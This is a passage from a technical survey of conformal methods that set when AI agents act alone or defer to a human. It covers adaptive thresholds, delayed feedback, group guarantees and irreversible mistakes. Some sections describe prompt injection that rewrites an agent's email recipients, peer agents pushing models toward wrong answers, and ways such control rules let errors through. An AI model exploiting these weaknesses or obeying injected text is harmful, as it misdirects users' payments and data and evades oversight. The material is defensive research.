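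Hu and Su also tested an act-or-escalate rule from earlier work, which acts when the set holds a single answer and otherwise asks a human. On questions where the peers had changed the averaged models' top answer from right to wrong, the rule acted on the wrong answer in 12.1% of cases and asked a human in most of the rest. It acted on the wrong answer in 71.4% of such cases for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model tested separately, and in 0.2% for Gemma-9B. Qwen2.5-32B was also the most confident model when it answered alone. The result shows that high confidence does not protect a model from this error, but one larger model is weak evidence about the effect of size, and all of these models are weaker than current ones.

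Weighting by question cannot fix this, because each question is as likely in one setting as in the other, so every weight is 1. In principle, the weights could reflect the difference between the settings if the peers' messages were treated as part of the case. But the attacker writes those messages and can change them after seeing any estimate, so there is no fixed new distribution to compare with the old one.

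Halving the target miss rate to 5% reduced wrong autonomous actions from 12.1% to 1.9% of the changed questions, but under pressure the system acted alone on only 2.6% of all questions, down from 9.2%. Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure brought the overall rate back to 90.0%, and the rate in the third row to 83.9%. It did this by enlarging the sets, so the system acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when it was calibrated and used without peers. Calibrating this way also requires the operator to know what the attack will look like.

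Hu and Su found that the rate at which a model switches to its peers' wrong answer predicts its losses better than its confidence or accuracy does, even when the rate is measured on a different type of task. They advise operators to compare models' switching rates before choosing one, and not to let a system act on single-answer sets when other agents can influence it.

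## Adjusting the threshold from feedback during use (2021 onward)

Reweighting old cases requires some idea of how new cases differ from them. An operator who learns the outcomes while the agent works can instead adjust the threshold after each one. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. It provides the long-run average guarantee described in the first section, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls weaker.

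### One step after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès worked with prediction sets that should miss the right answer in a share α of cases. Their method keeps a working miss rate a and builds each set as ordinary conformal prediction would for that rate. After each outcome, it updates the rate:

new a = a + γ × (α − e).

Here e is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α at 10% and γ at 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises a by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

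The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls. After T cases, the rate equals its starting value plus γ times the gap between the permitted number of misses, α × T, and the actual number. Because the rate is bounded, the gap is too. With these settings and a starting rate of 0.1, there can be at most 21 misses too many, or 181 too few, however long the stream. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing the set.

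Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily forecasts of how much a stock's price would move. For shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, intervals set to a fixed 10% miss rate missed far more often than that during the 2008 financial crisis, even though the researchers recalibrated them daily on the previous five years of data. The adaptive intervals stayed as close to the target as random variation would allow. The paper shows four stocks in detail, chosen from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and reports that the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Each plotted rate averages about two years of trading, so two weeks of frequent misses would barely change it.

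### From prediction sets to actions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, applied the same update to decisions, without building prediction sets. For the office agent, let caution c be 1 minus the deference threshold, so that the agent never defers at c = 0 and always defers at c = 1 or more. The loss is again 1 for a wrong action and 0 otherwise. After each proposal,

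new c = c + η × (loss − α),

where η is the step size. At a target of 1% and a step size of 0.1, an error raises caution by 0.099 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001.

The guarantee requires the agent to be "eventually safe". This means that, for some caution level c_safe and some number of steps K, if caution stays at or above c_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most α. Lekeufack and colleagues allow K to exceed 1 because a robot may need several steps to swerve. For an agent that can hand over every case to a reliable mentor, c_safe is 1 and K is 1. If the mentor's mistakes count as losses and their average loss exceeds α, no level of caution meets the condition.

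The average loss after t steps is then at most

α + ((c_safe − c₁)/η + K)/t,

where c₁ is the starting caution. The proof again compares two expressions for the same quantity. Adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals α plus the total rise in caution divided by ηt. Caution cannot rise more than Kη above c_safe, because at that level the losses are too small to push it further.

If the office agent starts at c = 0, the gap to c_safe is 1. With η = 0.1, the bracketed term is 10 + 1 = 11.

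| Proposals so far | Slack above the 1% target | Errors the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 percentage points | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 21 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 points | 111 |

An agent that starts by deferring everything has a gap of 0, so the bound allows only one error more than the target. The agent needs 300 proposals without an error to relax its threshold to 0.30.

This guarantee suits work where a single failure does little harm. In a simulated factory, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and the loss was the share of items it failed to grasp. The rule kept the average loss within 5% over 1,000 runs, and the robot grasped about as many items as it did under a controller given the right belt speed from the start.

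A second simulation, in which a robot crossed a busy area among pedestrians taken from drone footage, shows that the guarantee does not rule out collisions. The robot's caution was the weight it gave to keeping away from people, and the target was an average distance of at least two metres to the nearest person. With a step size of 50, the robot hit someone, even though its average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target. With step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, it crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A single scene is little evidence of how often such a robot would collide.

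### The controller spends its error budget

An error is the signal that the rule has relaxed too far. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which uses this update to restrain AI agents, constructs a worst case in which every action is harmful until caution reaches the safe level. With the office's settings, the agent makes 11 errors in a row before caution passes 1. It then defers on every proposal while caution falls by 0.001 each time. As soon as caution drops below 1, the agent acts and errs, and caution jumps back up.

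From then on, the agent makes one error in every 100 proposals for as long as it runs. Marginal risk is exactly on target, but selective risk is 100% because every action the agent takes on its own is wrong. The update stores only the current level of caution, so it keeps returning to a level at which the agent has already failed, whereas a person would stop trying after the first few failures.

Long quiet periods are also dangerous. If nothing goes wrong for 10,000 proposals, caution falls by 10, far below the level at which the agent stops deferring. If every action then began to fail, the agent would make 112 errors in a row before it deferred again, yet the average over the whole period would still be within the bound. Overman and Bayati prevent this in one of their experiments by never letting caution fall below zero. This floor can only add caution, so the bound still holds, and it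 now applies to every stretch of the stream, so no 100 consecutive proposals can contain more than 12 errors. However, all 12 could be payments that nobody can undo, and later correct actions would not make up for them.

A larger step size η shortens the bursts of errors but makes the agent erratic. With η set to 1, a single error raises caution by 0.99, so the agent hands over nearly everything and needs 99 proposals without an error to return to its earlier level of caution. With a smaller step, caution changes more smoothly, but the agent makes more errors before it becomes cautious enough.

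With a fixed step, the threshold keeps moving even when conditions are stable. Over a million proposals, a threshold with a true marginal risk of exactly 1% would produce 10,000 errors, give or take 100. The controller allows at most 11 more than 10,000. To hold the count that tightly, it has to tighten after errors and loosen after successes even when they are due to chance. Gui and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any rule that controls the long-run count so closely. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, the threshold settles when the data are stable, but the long-run bound is looser and the threshold reacts more slowly to later changes. Gui and colleagues also give a method that runs ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the error count would otherwise leave its permitted range.

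### Late, noisy and missing outcomes

The update assumes that the operator learns the outcome before the next decision. But in an office, a wrong payment may go unnoticed until the supplier complains.

One remedy for delayed feedback is to rotate cases among several copies of the rule. With a delay of five steps, the first copy handles cases 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second handles cases 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each copy's last outcome is available by the time its next case arrives. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, use this division to prove a long-run bound that depends on the delay. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same method for a system that receives outcomes only when it requests them.

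Because the copies do not share what they learn, each can make its own errors. With the office's settings and a delay of 100 proposals, about 100 copies could make 11 errors each, or 1,100 in all. Overman and Bayati instead keep one level of caution and update it whenever an outcome arrives. They prove that a delay of at most D steps adds only D to the bracket in the bound, raising it from 11 to 111 here. After 10,000 proposals, the slack is 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the 1% target. In their worst case, the agent makes 111 errors before feedback stops it. The remaining reports then raise caution to about 11, and the agent defers on everything for roughly 10,000 proposals. If errors were discovered only at the end of the month, the bound would allow every action that month to be wrong.

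How much a delay matters also depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt compared the delay with how long past forecast errors help predict later ones. The ratio of the two explained the quality of the intervals well in simulations where each error partly carried over into the next, but less well when the data switched between hidden regimes. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that earlier methods for delayed outcomes ignore a practical limit on how many pending cases a system can track at once. An office that can follow up only 50 open payments will never learn how some of the others ended.

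Noise in the outcomes is less harmful as long as it averages out. Overman and Bayati show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, random errors in the recorded loss with a mean of zero and a spread of σ add σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/t) to the bound after t proposals. For σ = 0.1, δ = 5% and 10,000 proposals, this is about a quarter of a percentage point. Biased records cause an error that does not shrink as proposals accumulate. If recipients report only half of the agent's mistakes, the real rate will be 2% when the controller holds the reported rate at 1%.

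The hardest case is an agent that learns outcomes mainly when it defers. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) studies a robot that asks an expert for help when its uncertainty is high. Otherwise it acts, and the expert steps in only with some small probability. The robot updates its uncertainty from these occasional corrections. The office agent is in a similar position, because the clerk sees the proposals it hands over, but the errors that count are in the actions it takes without asking. Random audits can supply the missing feedback. If the clerk checks a random tenth of these actions and counts each error found ten times, the recorded loss is right on average, but each error found raises the agent's caution ten times as much. Overman and Bayati list sparse and fallible labels among the limits of their method, and add that a long-run rate is a poor tool against extremely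 rare catastrophes.

### Tests that stay valid at every moment

An operator can also use feedback to decide when an agent may begin to act at a threshold. The agent defers until past outcomes show that the threshold is safe. The operator will want to check the evidence after every case, but an ordinary statistical test does not allow this, because each check is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck.

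The betting argument from Kotte's comparison of bounds solves this problem. If the threshold's true risk is α or more, the probability that the gambler's starting stake of 1 *ever* grows to 1/δ is at most δ. This result, Ville's inequality, holds over the whole stream, so the operator can check the stake as often as they like and act as soon as it reaches 1/δ.

Conformal Selective Acting, which Khosravi and Huo published in May 2026, runs one such gambler for each candidate threshold. The method works as follows.

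1. The model answers a question, and the system scores its uncertainty.
2. The system releases the answer if the score is at or below the current threshold, and withholds it otherwise.
3. An automatic checker marks the answer right or wrong, even if the system withheld it.
4. For each threshold that would have released the answer, the system multiplies the stake by 1 + bα if the answer was right and by 1 − b(1 − α) if it was wrong, where b is the size of the bet.
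5. A threshold passes when its stake reaches a fixed bar, which is 300 for 15 thresholds and a δ of 10%. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has passed, and releases nothing until one has.

The bet must depend only on earlier outcomes. Khosravi and Huo set it to the margin between α and the threshold's observed error rate, divided by (1 − α)², with an upper limit. These bets are small when α is small. A threshold with no errors needs about 95 answers to pass at a target of 20%, about 2,060 at 5%, and about 56,000 at 1%. At the largest bet the method permits, about 1,130 would be enough at 1%, though a single error would then halve the stake. Khosravi and Huo prove that their certification time grows at the best possible rate as the margin and δ shrink. The proof holds α fixed, so it doesn't rule out bets that certify faster at strict targets.

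When every action is wrong, this procedure, unlike the controller, never lets the agent act, because the gamblers have no margin to bet on and no threshold passes. The agent learns that its actions are wrong from answers it withheld, without harming anyone, provided that the checker can mark them. If the checker marks only released answers, the guarantee still holds, but the agent can never move to a more permissive threshold. An agent with a mentor could compare its withheld proposals with what the mentor did.

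### What the guarantee assumes

The model and its score may change during use, but only between rounds, so that an answer's outcome cannot influence the answer itself. The error rate among released answers must also not fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. The office agent violates this condition because this rate rises again at the strictest threshold. Khosravi and Huo try to meet the condition by recalibrating the score once on separate data.

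The method assumes that a threshold stays safe once it has passed, and this is the assumption that matters most when conditions change. In the basic version, a pass is permanent, so the old certificate would stay in force after the office took over its competitor. A second version cancels all certificates at fixed intervals and needs about 100 to 400 rounds to reissue them each time. It tolerates some drift within an interval, but someone has to choose the interval and the drift allowance in advance. In an experiment with a model that the researchers retrained between rounds, the estimated safe threshold dropped three times over eight rounds.

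Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, selective risk stays below

α + drift allowance + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/N)

at all times, where N is the number of answers released so far. (The full bound has some smaller terms.) Withholding answers does not shrink the slack. The paper leaves the constant unspecified. If it were 1, the slack with a δ of 10% would be 15 percentage points after 100 released answers and 1.5 points after 10,000. The early slack is therefore no smaller than the controller's. The protection lies elsewhere, in that the agent acts only at thresholds whose true risk is within the target, so any early cluster of errors is bad luck and not the result of testing where the limit lies.

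### 480 streams and sixteen shifts

Khosravi and Huo tested the method on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions, using open models with error rates of 5% to 34%. They ran six targets ten times on each set, for a total of 480 streams. The running error rate among released answers never exceeded the target in any stream. Conformal risk control also never exceeded the target, but it never acted in 26 of the 48 combinations of question set and target, compared with 15 for the new method. The weighted method of Barber and colleagues exceeded the target in 142 streams.

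The count of violations leaves out the first 500 released answers in each stream, the ones the hospital would worry about most. The streams are also long because each one repeats the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, which matters for certification. On a set of school mathematics problems with a 5% target, 2.6% of the released answers were wrong. By the paper's betting formula, a threshold with that error rate needs about 9,000 answers to pass, but the test set holds 1,055 questions. At the same 5% target, the cap in the hospital's contract, the method acted on none of the other seven sets, including every medical one.

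For the sixteen shift conditions, the researchers reordered the questions by difficulty, for instance from easy to hard. Each condition had ten streams.

| Method | Conditions with a violation | Conditions in which it never acted | Streams with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Conformal risk control | 4 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
| *Learn then Test* | 4 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 40 of 160 |
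| Weighted conformal prediction | 12 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 99 of 160 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 135 of 160 |
| Always acting | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

According to the abstract, the new method is safe and acts in every condition, but it never acted in nine of these sixteen. The comparison also puts adaptive conformal inference at a disadvantage, because that method guarantees a long-run average over all cases, not a limit on selective risk at every moment. A method can meet a target for risk over all cases (marginal risk) while exceeding it for selective risk. When Khosravi and Huo adapted the anytime-valid method of Xu and colleagues to a simulated stream with a 10% target, marginal risk was 4.2% but selective risk was 14.7%.

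In five further tests, the researchers retrained the model between rounds on its own correct answers. The method had no violations in 100 replays and acted on at least half of the questions, though the error targets were between 15% and 40%. On Spanish health-licensing questions, it released nothing at targets of 20% and 25%. At 30%, it released 91% of the answers with an error rate of 27.2%, barely better than the 28.5% from releasing them all. On competition mathematics with a 40% target, the running error rate reached 57.7% at one point after the first 500 releases. The researchers did not count this as a violation because they added the slack to the limit for that test.

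Checking fewer answers slowed the method about as much as the theory predicts. When the checker marked a random tenth of the answers on a set of mathematics problems, the first threshold passed after about 705 rounds instead of 70. Average risk stayed within the 40% target, but violations occurred in six of 20 runs instead of one.

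## Average guarantees and rare high-stakes cases (2020 onward)

Adjusting a threshold during use can keep an error rate on target as conditions change, but that rate is still an average over every kind of case. In the office, payments to new accounts make up 1% of proposals. An agent that gets all of these wrong and everything else right makes 100 errors in 10,000 proposals, so its marginal risk is 1% and it meets a 1% target.

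### How wrong a small group can be

Suppose a group makes up a share p of all cases and has an error rate of r. The group alone adds p × r to the marginal risk, so if marginal risk is at most α,

r ≤ α/p.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves this for the arguments of tool calls and notes that no tighter bound is possible, because r equals α/p when all the errors fall in the group. The table applies the bound to a 1% target. The last two columns show what it would take to hold the group itself to 1% by lowering the overall target.

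| Group's share of cases | Highest error rate in the group | Overall target that holds the group to 1% | Calibration cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.5% | 199 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 999 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01% | 9,999 |

With a limit on selective risk, p is the group's share of the actions taken, which can be even smaller. Suppose the agent hands over most payments, so that only 20 of the 8,000 actions it takes are payments. A 1% limit allows 80 errors, so all 20 payments could be wrong, along with 60 emails.

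Real gaps can be much smaller than this worst case. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a program that decides which intensive-care alarms to suppress. The risk limit was 5%, and the overall risk met it every time. The risk was 2.9% when all the monitor's signals were present, but 7.5% in the 6% of evaluations with no usable pulse signal. The 7.5% figure is based on only 16 errors, some of which are the same event counted in more than one run.

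The groups that an average guarantee covers poorly are often the ones that matter most. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease. The forecast ranges contained the true value as often as intended overall, but too rarely for the high-risk subgroup in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and target. The shortfall was concentrated among patients at high clinical risk, while common demographic groups such as men were well covered.

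### When stricter thresholds widen the gap

A stricter threshold may not protect payments along with everything else. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text that abstaining more often can widen the accuracy gap between the worst-served group and the others.

In the chosen datasets, models tend to rely on a misleading clue. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may be the ones nobody has diagnosed or treated.

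Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the models identified hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell. The models were more confident in their wrong answers for that group than in their right ones, so a stricter threshold removed the right answers first.

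Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across the groups at random. The real classifiers did worse on the worst group than the imaginary ones. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in all groups. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. The models are long out of date, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current agents, but any score that rates some errors as very safe can have this effect.

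### No useful guarantee for every single case

In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) gives the example of an overall error rate of 5% that is 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarks that both could object to calling it 5%. A guarantee for each individual case would rule out such gaps, but Vovk also proves that no method can give a useful one without assumptions about the data.

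If an email's exact wording, sender and time have no chance of recurring, the calibration set contains no identical email. The agent may handle this email correctly, or it may always fail on it and a tiny range of nearly identical ones. The calibration data would look practically the same in both cases. A method that assumes nothing must be safe in both, so it has to treat the email as a likely failure.

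For prediction sets, this means that each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. A program that files letters under ten headings with a 90% guarantee for every letter would have to list at least nine headings on average. By the same argument, if an agent's chance of a wrong action must be at most 1% in every such case, it can act in at most 1% of them and must defer in the rest. It can act more often on cases that recur exactly, such as an identical calendar entry each week, or if the operator assumes that similar cases have similar error rates.

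Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, consider a weaker guarantee. In their example, a doctor's forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but might be right for none of those under 25. The weaker guarantee requires forecasts to be right for 95% of every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. By the α/p bound, forecasts that are wrong at most 0.5% of the time overall would achieve this, but the forecast ranges would have to be extremely wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better.

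The guarantee is difficult to meet because it covers every group. When patients' records are detailed enough that no two are alike, past cases cannot rule out the possibility that a patient's record fully determines whether the forecast fails. The patients with failed forecasts would then form a group. Adding enough other patients to make this group 10% of the population gives it an error rate ten times the overall rate. Keeping that below 5% requires an overall rate of at most 0.5%.

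### Groups named in advance

A guarantee is possible for categories that the operator names beforehand. Vovk's method compares each new case only with calibration cases of the same category. The office would set one threshold from past payments and another from past emails. If the cases within each category are exchangeable, the usual argument applies to each category separately.

With 99 reviewed payments and no errors below the threshold, the office could guarantee an average error rate of 1% for payments. To get the same guarantee from a target for all proposals, it would need 9,999 reviewed proposals with no errors. A random sample would have to include about 9,900 proposals to contain 99 payments, so the reduction in review work comes from selecting payments for review instead of sampling from all proposals. Calibrating payments separately also stops errors in emails from making the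 payment threshold stricter.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) simulated three equally common groups with losses from 0 to 4 and a target of 0.5. A single threshold gave an average loss of 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. Separate thresholds brought the loss close to 0.5 in every group.

Groups can also overlap. A payment might be large, urgent and to a foreign account. Splitting cases by every combination of these three properties gives eight categories, some with hardly any cases. Barber and colleagues suggest calibrating each overlapping group as a whole, then using the most cautious result among a case's groups.

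*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* compared these options using 100 calibration cases, three yes-or-no labels and a target miss rate of 10%.

| Method | Miss rate in the rare group | Average size of prediction sets |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all cases | 12.1% | – |
| Eight separate categories | 0.5% | 6.30 |
| Overlapping groups, results merged | 6.2% | 4.59 |

The sets in the middle row rule out very few of the eight possible answers, because when a category has too few cases, its sets must include every answer.

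The number of groups cannot grow without limit either. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a collection of groups by the largest number of cases it can divide in every possible way. If this number is small compared with the number of cases in the smallest protected group, the guarantee widens the ranges only slightly. If the groups can divide almost any set about twice the size of the calibration data in every possible way, the method again produces the very wide ranges needed to protect every group.

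*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a partial way around the impossibility result, using weights instead of groups. It requires the weighted miss rate to equal α for a chosen weighting of cases. Weighting payments 1 and everything else 0 gives the guarantee for payments. Weighting each payment by its amount would hold the miss rate to α per pound instead of per payment, so misses could not be concentrated in the largest sums.

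### A threshold for each kind of argument

A single action can also mix high and low stakes. A tool call that sends an email contains a recipient, a body and perhaps an attachment. Text from a web page may properly influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. Attackers exploit this influence by hiding instructions in text the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

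*Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore sets a separate threshold for each argument role, such as target (recipients and accounts), credential, command or content. The system scores each argument by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's request. It sets each threshold by applying the conformal risk control rule to past arguments in that role, counting a loss whenever it lets through an argument that the untrusted text changed against the user's wishes. If an argument scores above its role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value where it has one, and otherwise stops or asks a human.

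The paper also shows the drawback of measuring only the average over all arguments. Suppose every violation affects an email body in one setting and a recipient in another. If the scores and the total number of violations are the same, a controller that has only those figures must act identically in both. To keep the violation rate among recipients at or below α, it must keep the overall rate at or below α times the recipients' share of arguments. It then blocks more harmless calls even in the first setting, where no violation affects a recipient.

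In the experiments, targets made up about 12% of arguments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of targets. The researchers replayed recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025 under attack, using the benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Both test agents against injected instructions, and AgentDojo does so in office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

The clearest failure occurred on InjecAgent with GPT-4o-mini. Under a 10% limit on the average over all arguments, the violation rate was 2.9%, but every attacked target argument got through, while no violated target got through with separate thresholds. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 10.5% of targets had violations under a 10% overall limit, and none did with separate thresholds.

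Separate thresholds also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. The table shows averages over the six models. The second and third defences imitate the approach of earlier security systems but do not fully reproduce them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if flagged calls are stopped | Tasks completed if flagged values are restored | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
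|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One fixed threshold for arguments | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Blocking whole calls | 1.0% | 22.0% | 27.2% | 44.8% |
| Conformal limit on the overall average | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold prevented most attacks and left far more tasks intact. But when the researchers changed the model or the type of attack, it kept target violations within a 2% limit only 61% of the time, whereas the role-based thresholds always did. Fixed thresholds set separately for each role, with no conformal step, also stayed within the limit every time, so the robustness came from splitting the arguments by role. Conformal calibration helped when the researchers had data from the new conditions, raising compliance from 89.4% to 97.5%. Since these were replays, agents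 could not try another approach after being blocked, and live agents might complete more tasks.

Giving rare roles more weight in a single average did not solve the problem. The weighted versions either exceeded a 1% limit on target violations, reaching 21.2% in the worst case, or completed very few tasks, as little as 0.4% on one model.

The score was easy to weaken. A score based on overlapping words ranked violations worse than chance when the attacker's exact words no longer appeared in the readable text. Recalibration still kept target violations below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless arguments. The guarantee also covers only argument values. An agent could still choose the wrong tool, skip a necessary step or leak information through an argument that counts as low-risk.

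The α/p bound also applies within each role, because the certified rate counts all arguments in a role, including those that nobody attacked. Attacks affected 85% to 94% of targets in the AgentDojo data, so the certified rate there was close to the rate among attacked arguments. If attackers interfered with only one payment in 200, a 1% limit on payments would allow every attack to succeed. The paper's remedy is to calibrate on attacked arguments alone. The resulting limit holds however rare attacks are, as long as new attacks resemble those used for calibration.

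### When a group is too rare to certify

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were the rarest role in the experiments. The calibration data contained between 0 and 22 of them, depending on the model and the random split. The certifiability floor, the smallest limit that the data can support, averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The second figure is high partly because some splits contained no credentials, which puts the floor at 100%. With all six models, the data fell far short of supporting a 1% limit for credentials.

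*Beyond Aggregate Risk* deals with this by pooling credentials with targets and commands. The pool has hundreds of arguments and a floor of 0.14% to 0.49%, so it can support a 1% limit. But that limit applies to the average over the pool, so the original problem recurs on a smaller scale. For GPT-4o, the floors imply that credentials make up roughly 14 of the pool's 500 or so arguments, or 3%. By the α/p bound, a 1% limit on the pool would still allow violations in about 36% of credentials.

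No credential violations got through in the tests, but the paper calls this an empirical result, not a certificate. Certifying a violation rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence would require about 300 credential cases without a violation. All six models together provided about 91, enough to certify a limit of about 3%.

An operator can collect more cases of a rare kind, or have the agent always defer on that kind. Always deferring adds little review work when the kind is rare. In the office, it would add at most 100 payments a month to the 2,000 proposals the clerk already reviews.

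### Guarantees for each action the agent chooses

Roles and types of proposal are fixed before calibration, but a user may want a guarantee for the cases in which the agent takes a particular action, such as recommending surgery. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* that a policy can be safe on average and still be unsafe when it recommends surgery, because safer decisions elsewhere lower the average risk.

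Calibrating the groups separately is harder here because the groups depend on the thresholds. Changing a threshold changes the prediction set, which can change the action and move the case into another group. Zhu and colleagues therefore set the thresholds for all actions together, in four steps.

1. Add the new case to the calibration set with one possible diagnosis filled in.
2. Search for thresholds, one for each action, that bring the miss rate among the cases leading to that action down to the target.
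3. Keep the diagnosis if it falls within those thresholds, and repeat for every other possible diagnosis.
4. Choose the action with the best worst-case result over the diagnoses that remain.

The theorem states that, for every action, the true diagnosis is in the set with probability at least 1 − α when the method chooses that action. However, the proof has a gap because it covers the action implied by thresholds fitted with the true diagnosis, which nobody knows at the time. The final action depends on all the remaining diagnoses and can differ from that one. The difference should be small when one extra case hardly changes the thresholds, which is least certain for rare actions.

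Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. To rate how good each action is for each diagnosis, they used a table that ChatGPT had generated for an earlier paper. With a 5% target, only the new method met the target for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of the test images, while the competing methods never did. It also made fewer critical errors.

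The guarantee was not very informative, though, because the sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, slightly more than the 3.25 of the best earlier method. The paper's table assigns "additional testing" to any set with more than one diagnosis, so in practice the system acted only when a single diagnosis remained.

The method also requires a finite list of actions. Zhu and colleagues suggest dividing continuous actions into steps, such as ranges of payment amounts, but an agent that writes free text has no such list.

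### Averages over documents

Even a guarantee for the right group allows results to vary between individual cases. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in summaries of medical texts. Its system highlights source sentences that seem important and missing from the summary, so that a clinician can check them. It uses *Learn then Test* to calibrate two thresholds, one for a sentence's importance and one for how well the summary covers it. The target was to leave at most 15% of a document's important omissions unhighlighted on average, with 95% confidence.

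The average stayed below 15% on all five collections, but single documents could be much worse.

| Source texts | Average share of omissions missed | Share missed at the 95th percentile | Share missed at the 99th percentile | Documents with at least one missed | Source sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 5.7% | 50% | 100% | 11.9% | 29.3% |
| X-ray reports | 2.0% | 0% | 100% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
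| Hospital stays | 10.4% | 33% | 67% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Notes for discharge summaries | 9.1% | 21% | 30% | 93.6% | 65.7% |
| Biomedical articles | 7.4% | 25% | 42% | 55.9% | 72.2% |

The first two kinds of text are short and usually have few omissions. The system either catches them all or, when there is only one and it fails to catch it, misses 100% of them. Long texts have many omissions, so the share missed varies less, but the system misses at least one in most documents. It missed at least one in nearly 94% of the notes for discharge summaries while staying well within its 15% target.

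Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a single omission can do. A missing drug allergy can be dangerous even if the clinician sees every other omission, but the loss counts the allergy the same as any other sentence. Bedi and colleagues say that their method could give more weight to serious omissions, but that no clinically validated weights exist for their data.

In a preliminary trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, highlighting raised the share of omissions caught by the clinician or the system from 50.4% to 79.0% without increasing review time. About a fifth still went unnoticed. A limit on the share of documents with any missed omission would address these misses more directly, but for long texts it would require highlighting far more than the 62% to 72% of sentences that clinicians already must check.

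## Mentors and mistakes that cannot be undone (2020 onward)

When risk is averaged over documents, good summaries can make up for bad ones. Averaging makes less sense when a single mistake can end the process, as when a surgical robot cuts an artery or the office agent sends the firm's whole balance to a thief. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call any irreparable mistake a catastrophe and replace the error rate with the chance of getting through every round without one.

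Let m₁ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first round, m₂ the chance in the second round given that the first went well, and so on. The chance of surviving T rounds is then the product

m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T.

The rounds do not have to be independent, because each factor is conditional on survival up to that point. The table applies the formula to the office agent, which takes 8,000 actions a month by itself.

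| Chance of catastrophe per action | Survives 100 actions | Survives a month | Survives a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 45% | 0.007% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.2% | 91% |

Even a risk per action that shrinks towards zero may not be enough. If each action in a run of T actions carried a risk of 1/√T, longer runs would have a lower risk per action but also a lower chance of survival. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total risk to approach the mentor's. Their measure, called regret, is the mentor's chance of surviving all T actions minus the agent's.

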